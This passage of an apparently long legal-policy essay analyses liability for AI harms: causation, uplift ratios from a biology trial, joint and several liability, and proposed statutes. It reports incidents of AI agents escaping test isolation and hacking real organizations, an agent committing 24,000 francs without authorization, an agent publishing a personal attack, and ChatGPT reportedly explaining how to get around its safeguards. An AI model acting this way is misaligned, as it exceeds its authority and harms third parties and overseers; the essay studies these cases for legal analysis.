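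The evidence that punitive damages deter is weaker. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared safety in American states that allow them with safety in states that don't, and found no significant deterrent effect. Few states disallow them, so the comparison could have missed a real effect, but it doesn't support Weil's proposal.

These results may not carry over well to frontier AI. OSHA and the environmental agencies regulate thousands of similar plants, which can learn from one another's fines. There are only a few large frontier developers, and no reported case has produced a penalty under the new state laws. The pollution study suggests that the first penalty could influence all of them if they expect more penalties to follow.

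Publicity may be a cheaper way to get a similar result. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about workplaces with penalties above a cutoff, usually around $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and below the cutoff and found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. California's anonymous annual summaries of AI incidents are unlikely to have this effect.

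## When has a model caused a harm?

A state can penalize a late report without showing that anyone was harmed, but to recover damages or response costs it must normally prove that the developer caused the harm. American courts divide causation into factual cause and legal cause. They usually decide factual cause with the but-for test, under which a company caused a harm if it would not have happened without the company's conduct. Legal cause, also called proximate cause, limits liability to harms closely enough connected to that conduct.

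Courts need this limit because the but-for test covers too much. If a burglar uses a ladder to climb through a window, the burglary might not have happened if the shop had not sold the ladder, but nobody would make the shop pay. Judges look mainly at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. They also consider whether someone else's later act (an "intervening act") was so independent or unexpected that responsibility should shift to that person.

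The claimant normally has to show that each kind of cause is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above 50 percent.

### An agent acts against instructions

Factual cause looks easy to establish in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI ran the agents and accepts that they carried out the attack, so the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test. That would be enough under strict liability.

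A negligence claim needs a narrower comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Suppose the nonprofit LASST is right that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking a compromised service offline. If a careful company would have waited longer, reasonable care would probably have prevented the break-in. Other mistakes might not have caused the harm. For example, forgetting to publish a safety framework would have broken a rule, but publishing it would not have stopped the agents.

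The people whose exposed credentials the agents used were careless, but that doesn't clear OpenAI, because a harm can have several but-for causes. Their carelessness could still affect how much OpenAI owes.

Legal cause is harder to establish, since nobody chose or predicted the route the agents took. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal to judge foreseeability at a general level, so that a developer need only have foreseen that agents sometimes go wrong. Yao thinks this helps to show that the developer should have taken care, but not how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user. The general approach suits OpenAI's test well because there was no outside user, and because the test measured hacking ability, which made a break-in the obvious danger if the isolation failed. Foreseeability would be harder to show if an agent emptied a bank account during a chemistry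 test.

OpenAI also can't argue that its agents' choices were someone else's intervening act, because AB 316, the California law LASST relies on, rules out that defence. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways.

Responsibility is less clear when a customer gives the instructions. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized the agent to contact people but not to spend that much. Yao considers the key fact to be whether the agent ever asked the man to approve the sponsorship.

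Yao borrows a rule from employment law for cases where an AI agent abandons its task altogether. An employer pays for harm done by a delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route, but usually not for harm done by one who drives off to visit friends. An AI agent has no money of its own, so Yao combines this rule with strict product liability, which would make the developer pay for harm the agent does after abandoning its task.

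### A person misuses a model

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. But a foreseeable crime doesn't break the chain of causation, especially if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. Frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

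Factual cause is the bigger obstacle, because the criminal might have succeeded without the model. The model's uplift is how much it increased the person's chance of success compared with whatever other means were available.

Suppose that 14 percent of people who attempt a dangerous task succeed with a developer's model, and 10 percent succeed without it. Of 100 people who use the model, 14 succeed, but 10 would have done so anyway. The model therefore accounts for 4 of the 14 successes, or 29 percent.

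In general, let *R* be the success rate with help divided by the success rate without it. For every *R* successes with help, there would have been one success without it, so the model accounts for *R* − 1 of them. The attributable fraction, meaning the share of successes due to the model, is:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

Here *R* is 1.4, and 0.4 divided by 1.4 is 29 percent. If a court knows only that a criminal used the model and succeeded, 29 percent is its best simple estimate of the chance that the criminal would have failed without the model.

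The result changes with the comparison. Keep the 14 percent success rate with the developer's model, and suppose the alternatives are these (all the rates are invented):

- **No model and no substitute.** The person relies on what they already know, and 4 percent succeed. *R* is 3.5 and the fraction is 71 percent.
- **Public information.** The person uses search engines and textbooks, and 10 percent succeed. *R* is 1.4 and the fraction is 29 percent.
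- **A rival's model.** The person switches to another company's chatbot, and 12 percent succeed. *R* is about 1.17 and the fraction is 14 percent.

A strict but-for test compares the model with whatever the person would actually have used instead. Comparing it with nothing is unrealistic for anyone with an internet connection. A rival's model may be the most realistic alternative, but if every company sold an equally helpful model, *R* would be 1 for each of them and none would owe anything, even though together they had raised the success rate from 10 to 14 percent. Public information is the better comparison for a liability rule, because developers then aren't liable for repeating a textbook and can't escape liability by pointing to other careless developers.

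A negligence claim changes the counterfactual. If the developer's mistake was to release the model with weak safeguards, the court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the same model had adequate ones. It would therefore have to consider where a user would have gone after the model refused.

### What the biology trial measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports what Hong and colleagues describe as the largest public randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the public information on the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material.

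The main result was that about 5.2 percent of the group with AI models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

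An *R* of 1.4 gives the same 29 percent as the example above, well short of more likely than not. But the interval is too wide to show whether the true share meets that standard. If *R* were 0.74, the models would have made people less likely to succeed and contributed nothing, but if it were 2.62, they would account for 62 percent of the successes, which would be enough to win.

These figures would be weak evidence about a real attack. The volunteers did not have to obtain dangerous materials in secret, produce them in large amounts or release them, and an attacker might be more determined or better trained. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much a newer model would help.

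The ratio for a whole attack can also differ from the ratio for one task. If an attack needed five independent steps and a model made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the attack would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed, and the attributable fraction would be 81 percent. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the group with models completed the full workflow slightly less often. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a large effect.

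Even a precise *R* would describe an average. Suppose a model misleads 2 of the 10 people who would have succeeded without it, but 14 people still succeed in total. Of those 14, 8 would have succeeded without the model, and it made the difference for the other 6, or 43 percent. The formula still gives 29 percent. It also leaves out cases where a model brings forward a crime that would have happened later.

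Evidence about the individual attacker could matter more than evidence about the average attacker. If the chat logs show that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the model found the mistake, a court could reasonably conclude that the model was decisive. Logs that show only textbook advice would suggest that it was not.

### All or nothing, or a share?

Under the usual rule, a defendant pays the whole loss if it probably caused it and nothing if it probably didn't. When statistics are the only evidence, the claimant therefore needs an *R* above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that under California law, families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects needed evidence that it had more than doubled the risk.

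Under proportional liability, the defendant would instead pay a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the loss. The table shows what the defendant would pay under each rule for an attack with $100 million in recoverable public costs.

| Ratio *R* | Attributable fraction | All-or-nothing charge | Proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74, bottom of the trial's interval | 0% | $0 | $0 |
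| 1.4, the trial's estimate | 29% | $0 | $29m |
| 2, the threshold | 50% | $0 | $50m |
| 2.62, top of the interval | 62% | $100m | $62m |

The usual rule deters poorly when the same uncertainty recurs. If *R* were always 1.4, a developer would never pay, even though its model caused more than a quarter of the attacks by people who used it. If *R* were always 2.62, it would pay for every attack, including the 38 percent that would have happened anyway. Shavell pointed out this problem in 1985 and showed that proportional liability gives companies the right incentive, because on average they pay for the harm they cause.

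Under proportional liability, however, companies pay for many harms they probably didn't cause, while victims of the harms they did cause are only partly compensated. Each side also has a reason to fight over every percentage point. The trial's range is so wide that a court would have little basis for choosing $29 million over $10 million or $50 million. Courts rarely use the rule outside a few special categories, such as some medical cases in which a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery. A legislature could adopt the rule for AI misuse, but would probably also have to choose the comparison and fund better trials.

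### Could one call have prevented the shooting?

In its complaint over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*). To win on this theory, the province has to prove that a call probably would have prevented the shooting.

It must first establish that OpenAI had a duty to call. Another plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). He argues that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for the shooter. In its November 18 request to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

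The therapists' rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), whose facts show how uncertain the effect of a warning can be. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman or her family, and about two months later the student killed her.

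If the court does find a duty to warn, legal cause should be fairly easy to establish. A duty to warn about violence exists to prevent it, so it would make little sense to hold that the shooter's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

To prove factual cause, the province must establish at least four links. The police had to be able to identify the shooter, they had to act on the tip, they had to find a lawful way to remove the danger, and the effect had to last for about eight months. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four holding would be only 41 percent. At 85 percent each, it would be 52 percent, enough for the province to prove factual cause.

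| Link | Evidence that would help the province | Evidence that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the shooter | OpenAI's account records contained a real name and usable location | The details were false or too vague |
| Acting on the tip | The police promptly followed up similar reports | Similar reports led to no visit |
| Removing the danger | The chats of June 2025 justified seizing weapons or a mental health assessment | The police had no legal grounds, or had already tried and failed |
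| Lasting until February | The shooter depended on weapons that the police would have taken | The shooter made the plan later or could easily have found other weapons |

The province's case looks strongest on identifying the shooter. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had a name, an email address, internet addresses and a general location for both of the shooter's accounts. Even if OpenAI's reviewers did recommend a referral, the police might have disagreed. But Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to take weapons from someone who isn't safe to have them, even if that person has committed no crime.

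The rest depends largely on Canadian evidence. In September, OpenAI told the court that the police officers, mental health workers and school officials were all in British Columbia, as was much of the evidence on causation. It added that the cases would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices", according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). If those institutions already knew about the danger and did not stop it, OpenAI could argue that one more warning would have changed nothing. The province could answer that a new report about gun violence might finally have prompted them to act.

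OpenAI also relies on the shooter's use of ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These facts help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but they matter less to the claim about the phone call, because a police visit about guns could have prevented an attack on any target. The province and the school district put the chat history at more than 29,000 messages, so the court may first have to settle what each side is counting.

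Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that 30 complaints filed in September accuse OpenAI's executives of protecting the company's image. If true, this would show that the executives had a bad reason for staying silent, but not that a call would have worked.

### Did ChatGPT itself contribute?

The province's other theory, that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking, requires a different comparison, with a safer chatbot that might have refused to discuss violence or directed the user to help. According to Global News, *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. That would be evidence of a defect, but the province would still have to show that the shooter would probably not have attacked without those conversations.

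An attributable fraction can't help here because nobody has measured how often people in the same position become violent with and without a chatbot. A person in Seattle may also have influenced the shooter. American prosecutors have charged her with conspiring with the shooter online and trying to arrange a livestream of the murders. Charlebois (2026) reports in *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* that she has pleaded not guilty and that her lawyers say the government misread the nearly 74,000 texts the two exchanged. If the charge is proved, ChatGPT could still be one of several but-for causes, but OpenAI could argue more convincingly that the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT. The texts could also help the province's claim about the phone call if they began early enough for police to have found them.

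OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This defence is about liability for words, so it fits the claim about ChatGPT's replies better than the claim about the missing phone call. California courts have sometimes held media companies responsible for physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey, and a teenager racing to find him forced another driver off the road. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict against the station because the station should have foreseen reckless driving. But the station had urged listeners to hurry, which is much more than a chatbot does when it only discusses guns.

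A similar case in Florida could produce an earlier ruling. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That defence is harder to use for Tumbler Ridge if two OpenAI employees did judge the account a credible threat.

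### Statutes that change the test

Legislators can replace the usual causation rules, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act did so for misuse. Under the New York State Senate's text, a harm inflicted by another person would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". This test of uplift doesn't require the model to have doubled the risk. A model that saved an attacker months of work could meet it even if the attacker would eventually have succeeded alone. But the draft did not define "substantially", so both sides could have claimed that a ratio of 1.4 supported them. The clause also defined the disasters that developers had to guard against, and did not itself give victims or the state a right to compensation.

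California's SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore compare its model's output with a textbook but not with a rival's chatbot. This rule is sensible, although it applies to a developer's safety duties and not to claims for damages. It could be too generous in practice, because each fact in a dangerous plan may be public while the model's real contribution is to select the right ones and correct the user's mistakes.

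Penalties that don't require proof of harm avoid the problem of causation. If British Columbia had required chatbot companies to report credible threats, it could have penalized OpenAI for failing to report one, without having to prove that the police would have prevented the shooting. *british columbia is suing openai*, a blog post by a lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer, argues that the province could pass such a law in a single session, and that this would address the problem more directly than years of litigation over an untested duty of care. The argument is strong for future cases. But a penalty would not pay for a new school unless the legislature set it very high, and a company afraid of penalties might report thousands of harmless users to the police.

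### Who has the evidence?

In most AI cases, the company that wants to disprove causation also holds the records. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations, and OpenAI refused, Narcity reports. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's December 3 unsealing order lets OpenAI withhold only one name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The plaintiffs were due to file the rest publicly on December 8, ten months after the shooting. On December 17, Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada.

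Even complete logs don't show what a model would have written under better safeguards. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same question can produce a harmful answer one day and a refusal the next. An expert could deal with this by replaying the conversation many times under each set of safeguards. If the harmful answer appeared in 300 of 1,000 replays with the original safeguards and in 3 of 1,000 with better ones, *R* would be 100, and the weak safeguards would account for 99 percent of such answers. Developers change and retire their models, so this works only if the developer has kept the old version, its settings and the whole conversation.

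Sometimes nobody knows which model was involved. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no log of it, and a written recipe doesn't show which chatbot produced it. An attacker who uses a chatbot only for advice may also leave no evidence like the stolen credentials that tied OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack.

**Keeping records** is the simplest remedy. The early RAISE text would have required developers to keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. Yao proposes that a developer's duty of care for its agents also include keeping logs that investigators can rely on. Keeping logs of every private conversation would put privacy at risk, so a legislature could require long-term storage only for agents' actions and for conversations that the developer's staff have flagged,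 which would have covered the shooter's first account.

**Shifting the burden of proof** would require the developer to show that it did not cause the harm. California's best-known example is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a companion in the eye. The companion could not tell who had shot him, so the court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't. The rule was reasonable for two careless defendants, but it would be much less fair to a dozen developers, most of whose models had nothing to do with the attack.

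In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a British Columbia case about a motorcycle accident, the Supreme Court of Canada held that claimants must normally prove but-for causation, except in some cases where several wrongdoers make that impossible. It also said that judges may infer causation from the facts without scientific precision. If the San Francisco court applied British Columbia's law, such an inference could help the province prove causation through a chain of events that nobody can test.

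The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which Tran describes as part of a move to reduce the disadvantage claimants face when they lack technical evidence. The directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. It can also presume causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a government could not use it to recover its response costs. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the EU never adopted, would have eased proof in negligence cases.

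A presumption of causation helps most when evidence is missing, and much less when good evidence shows a modest effect. A developer facing a reliable ratio of 1.4 could rebut the presumption by showing that the model was probably not decisive. But a developer that had deleted its logs or failed to keep the old model would lose the case unless it could find other proof.

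## How is the bill divided when several parties contributed?

When a harm has several causes, a state may be able to bill three or four parties for the same expense. It then matters whether each owes the whole sum or only a share, because often one of them will have no money.

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide from the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes the parties behind a typical agent. One company trained the model, a vendor built it into a product, a business gave the agent credentials and a task, and an employee started the agent, sometimes without telling the legal or IT staff. Tests can also involve a contractor, and freely downloadable models can involve the website that hosts them. The victim may have been careless too.

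| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and the decision to release | How the model behaved in tests; what it did later, if the developer runs it |
| Company that deploys the model | The agent's credentials, tools and permissions | Its own systems and customers, but little about the training |
| Testing contractor | The test network and its connections | How it set up the network, but perhaps not what the model can do |
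| User | The goal and the instructions | Their own purpose |
| Host of open weights (a site that lets anyone download a model) | Its own copy of the model | Who uploaded it and how many people downloaded it, but not what they did with it |
| Public body that an agent attacked | Its passwords, software updates and backups | Weaknesses that its staff had already found |

A supplier of ordinary software could also be one of the contributors. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in a product from the software company JFrog, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. OpenAI could ask JFrog to share the cost, but it would struggle to prove that JFrog was careless, because nobody had found the flaw before.

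### A $12 million bill with three debtors

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the escaped agent and the hospitals, a statute makes the whole $12 million recoverable. The developer had switched off a safeguard, a contractor had left the test network open to the internet, and a volunteer tester had carelessly given the agent a real hospital password. A court assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 percent to the contractor and 20 percent to the volunteer, who is insolvent.

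Under **joint and several liability**, the state can collect all $12 million from the developer. The developer can then recover $3.6 million from the contractor through a contribution claim, in which one debtor asks another to repay its share. A claim against the volunteer would be worthless, so the developer ends up paying $8.4 million.

Under **several-only liability**, each party owes only its own share. The state collects $6 million from the developer and $3.6 million from the contractor, for a total of $9.6 million, and loses the volunteer's $2.4 million. It also has to win against both companies to collect that total.

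Some courts divide an insolvent party's share among the others, as a California appeal court did in 1983. Here the developer and contractor would split the missing $2.4 million in the ratio 50 to 30. The developer would then pay $7.5 million in all and the contractor $4.5 million.

**Comparative fault** reduces a claim by the claimant's own share of the blame. Suppose the hospitals had ignored a warning about the password and the court assigned 10 percent of the blame to the state. The other parties' shares would fall in proportion, to 45, 27 and 18 percent.

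| Rule | State collects | Developer bears | Contractor bears | State bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $12m | $8.4m | $3.6m | $0 |
| Joint and several, with the insolvent share divided | $12m | $7.5m | $4.5m | $0 |
| Several-only | $9.6m | $6m | $3.6m | $2.4m |
| Joint and several, state 10% at fault | $10.8m | $7.56m | $3.24m | $1.2m |
| Several-only, state 10% at fault | $8.64m | $5.4m | $3.24m | $3.36m |

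American states use different rules. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as repair bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than 50 percent of the responsibility, so the developer in this example, at exactly 50 percent, would owe only $6 million there. A cost-recovery statute should specify its own rule and whether the state's carelessness counts, rather than leave both to these general laws.

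Settlements can also change the result. If the state settled in good faith with the contractor for $1 million, California law would normally protect the contractor from the developer's contribution claim. The developer would then bear $11 million.

### When can a court split a clean-up bill?

Joint and several liability traditionally applies when several parties cause a single harm that nobody can sensibly divide. *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) shows that the US Supreme Court requires little precision when a judge divides a harm.

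A farm-chemical distributor, Brown & Bryant, had spilled pesticides for years at a site in Arvin, California. Two railroads, including the one that had defeated Flagstaff in court, owned part of the land. The distributor ran out of money, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. The governments wanted the railroads and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, to pay the whole cost.

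The trial judge calculated the railroads' share by multiplying three fractions. Their land made up 19 percent of the site, the distributor leased that land for 45 percent of the time it operated at the site, and the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two thirds of the pollution that needed cleaning up. The result was roughly 6 percent, which the judge raised to 9 percent to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted this estimate. The distributor could not pay its much larger share, so the governments bore most of the bill.

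The defendant bears the burden of justifying a split, which system logs could make easier in an AI case. If agents from two developers entered a hospital network separately, and one damaged 30 computers while the other damaged 10, a court could divide the repair bill 75 to 25. But the hospital would have had to search the whole network even if only one agent had got in, so the search cost is much harder to divide.

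### The Irregular tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. It found six in which the models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, the earliest in April 2026. The outside testing company Irregular had conducted the exercises. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular noticed.

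Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. It exploited weak passwords and other flaws to take credentials and get into the database of a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026).

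A court would probably treat these as three separate harms because they affected different organizations. If Anthropic and Irregular were both legally responsible, each victim could collect its whole loss from Anthropic under joint and several liability. Anthropic could then seek contribution from Irregular.

Irregular provided the test environment, so it could owe a substantial share. But the models lacked their usual safeguards, Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where they could look, and Anthropic did not discover the April break-in until July. SC Media reports that Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular might give a different account, and the contract may specify who had to check the connection.

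Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, which would put more of the blame on the test network. The evidence only partly supports that view. The unreleased model stopped when it recognized a real system, while Opus 4.7 continued, although in two of its four runs it wrongly concluded that the company was a deliberate part of the exercise. A court could reasonably give Anthropic a larger share of the blame for the Opus break-in than for the unreleased model's. It could also reduce the Opus victim's claim because of the weak passwords.

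Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This approach is sensible because a developer that checks its contractor's work creates a second chance to prevent an accident. But the statement is neither a promise to pay everyone's costs nor a waiver of any claim against Irregular.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor the host can delete those copies. The developer also can't add safeguards to the copies or cut off a dangerous user, so its last chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to publish. Its share of the bill should therefore depend on what it knew at that point, and especially on whether it had tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

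A person who retrains a model to write malicious software should usually owe more than the model's developer, but may be impossible to find. Suppose a court assigns 90 percent of a $12 million loss to that person and 10 percent to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe the full $12 million, which is harsh if it took care. It would owe only $1.2 million under several-only liability, but the public would bear the other $10.8 million if the person can't be found. A threshold like Texas's would protect developers with small shares of the blame while still letting a court charge the full loss to a developer that was mainly to blame for a reckless release.

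A host knows much less about a model than its developer does, so the case for assigning it a large share is weak unless it kept offering the model after a credible warning. Federal law also shields websites from many claims over material that others upload, though it is unsettled whether this protects a site that distributes model weights.

*Burlington Northern* would help open-weight developers if a legislature copied Superfund too closely. Shell knew that some of its chemicals spilled during deliveries, but the Supreme Court held that Shell had not arranged for their disposal because it had not intended to dispose of anything. A developer could likewise know that some people would misuse its model without intending the misuse. To reach that developer, the statute would have to name the release of weights as a ground for liability.

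**Market-share liability** applies when nobody can identify whose product did the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A later ruling confirmed that no company had to cover another's share.

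*Sindell* divides liability by market share, which fits AI models badly unless they are close copies of one another. Suppose investigators recover a malicious program that any of three open-weight models could have written, and those models account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of downloads. If downloads measure market share, their developers would pay $7.2 million, $3.6 million and $1.2 million of a $12 million loss. The DES pills in *Sindell* followed the same formula, but AI models differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Counting downloads would charge the developer of a popular, fairly safe model more than the developer of a dangerous model with few users. The criminal might also have used a model that isn't open.

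### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make both developers and users answer for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a separate test for each:

- An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
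- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The developer's test covers more conduct than some of Hawley's descriptions suggest. He has spoken of companies that design agents recklessly, but "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are closer to the language of negligence. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, even describes Hawley's position as strict developer liability.

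The operator's test is harder to interpret because it seems to depend on whether the agent was reckless. Recklessness normally means that a person knew about a serious risk and ignored it, which makes little sense for software. In a newspaper article that MeriTalk quotes, Hawley referred instead to users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version would be much easier for a court to apply.

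In the Irregular tests, Anthropic clearly had reason to know that its models could hack, because it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be about its safeguards. If Irregular counted as an operator, it could argue that it did not know the agents could reach real companies.

The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offences, but a court order blocking an offence doesn't repay a state's expenses. If an agent damaged a public agency's own computers, the agency might be able to recover its response costs under the existing act. Taxpayers would probably still pay for police and ambulances. MeriTalk's summary includes no rule for dividing a loss between a developer and an operator, so the courts might have to create one.

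Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed going further at a Senate hearing on September 30. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested giving consumers a right to sue both developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack, and recommended strict liability for both when such an attack causes serious physical injury or death.

Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, but a day later LaCasse mentioned only plans to do so. On November 18, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals for the Congress that begins in January. The list also includes Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which,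 according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing legislation will be difficult, partly because President Trump opposes anything that could hold the industry back.

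### Developer first, or whoever directed the use?

Hawley argues that developers should pay, as other manufacturers do when a faulty product hurts someone. Developers are usually best able to fix a dangerous model for every user at once. They are also easier to find than anonymous users and more likely to have money or insurance.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that Hawley co-sponsored, would put this idea into practice. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deployed the system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorization, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available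 and solvent.

This would give a state one solvent defendant and a fallback if the developer failed. But a deployer that gave an agent reckless permissions could avoid liability too easily if it were allowed to leave the case whenever the developer could pay. The bill's wording also fits open-weight models poorly, since many of their licences allow anyone to modify them.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece from a conservative outlet, argues for charging whoever committed the act. It compares Hawley's proposal to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. It also warns that heavy liability could slow American companies competing with China.

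The comparison works well for the article's own example, a group of human hackers who impersonate American officials, but badly for the Hugging Face attack, because no outside criminal was using the AI and its developer was running it.

Existing law gives users and deployers reasons to be careful. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Making developers pay every bill would weaken this incentive, and users often know things about their plans that a developer can't.

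Responsibility can also change during a single task. Yao describes a software maintainer's report that a coding agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it write blog posts but had not reviewed this one. The operator chose the goal and gave the agent freedom to publish, which supports charging the operator a share of the bill. But nobody asked for a personal attack, so the developer might owe a share too. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the operator had authorized.

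The state should be able to collect from a responsible developer first, leaving the developer to claim contribution from whoever directed the use. The public then gets its money without waiting for the companies to settle their dispute, and a careless operator still pays if it can. For open-weight models, the state should have to show that the release itself was careless.

### Contracts can move the final cost

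Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability, and a limitation clause caps what one party can claim from the other. According to Reworked, a workplace technology outlet, all major providers of AI to businesses disclaim warranties about accuracy and exclude liability for indirect losses, and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

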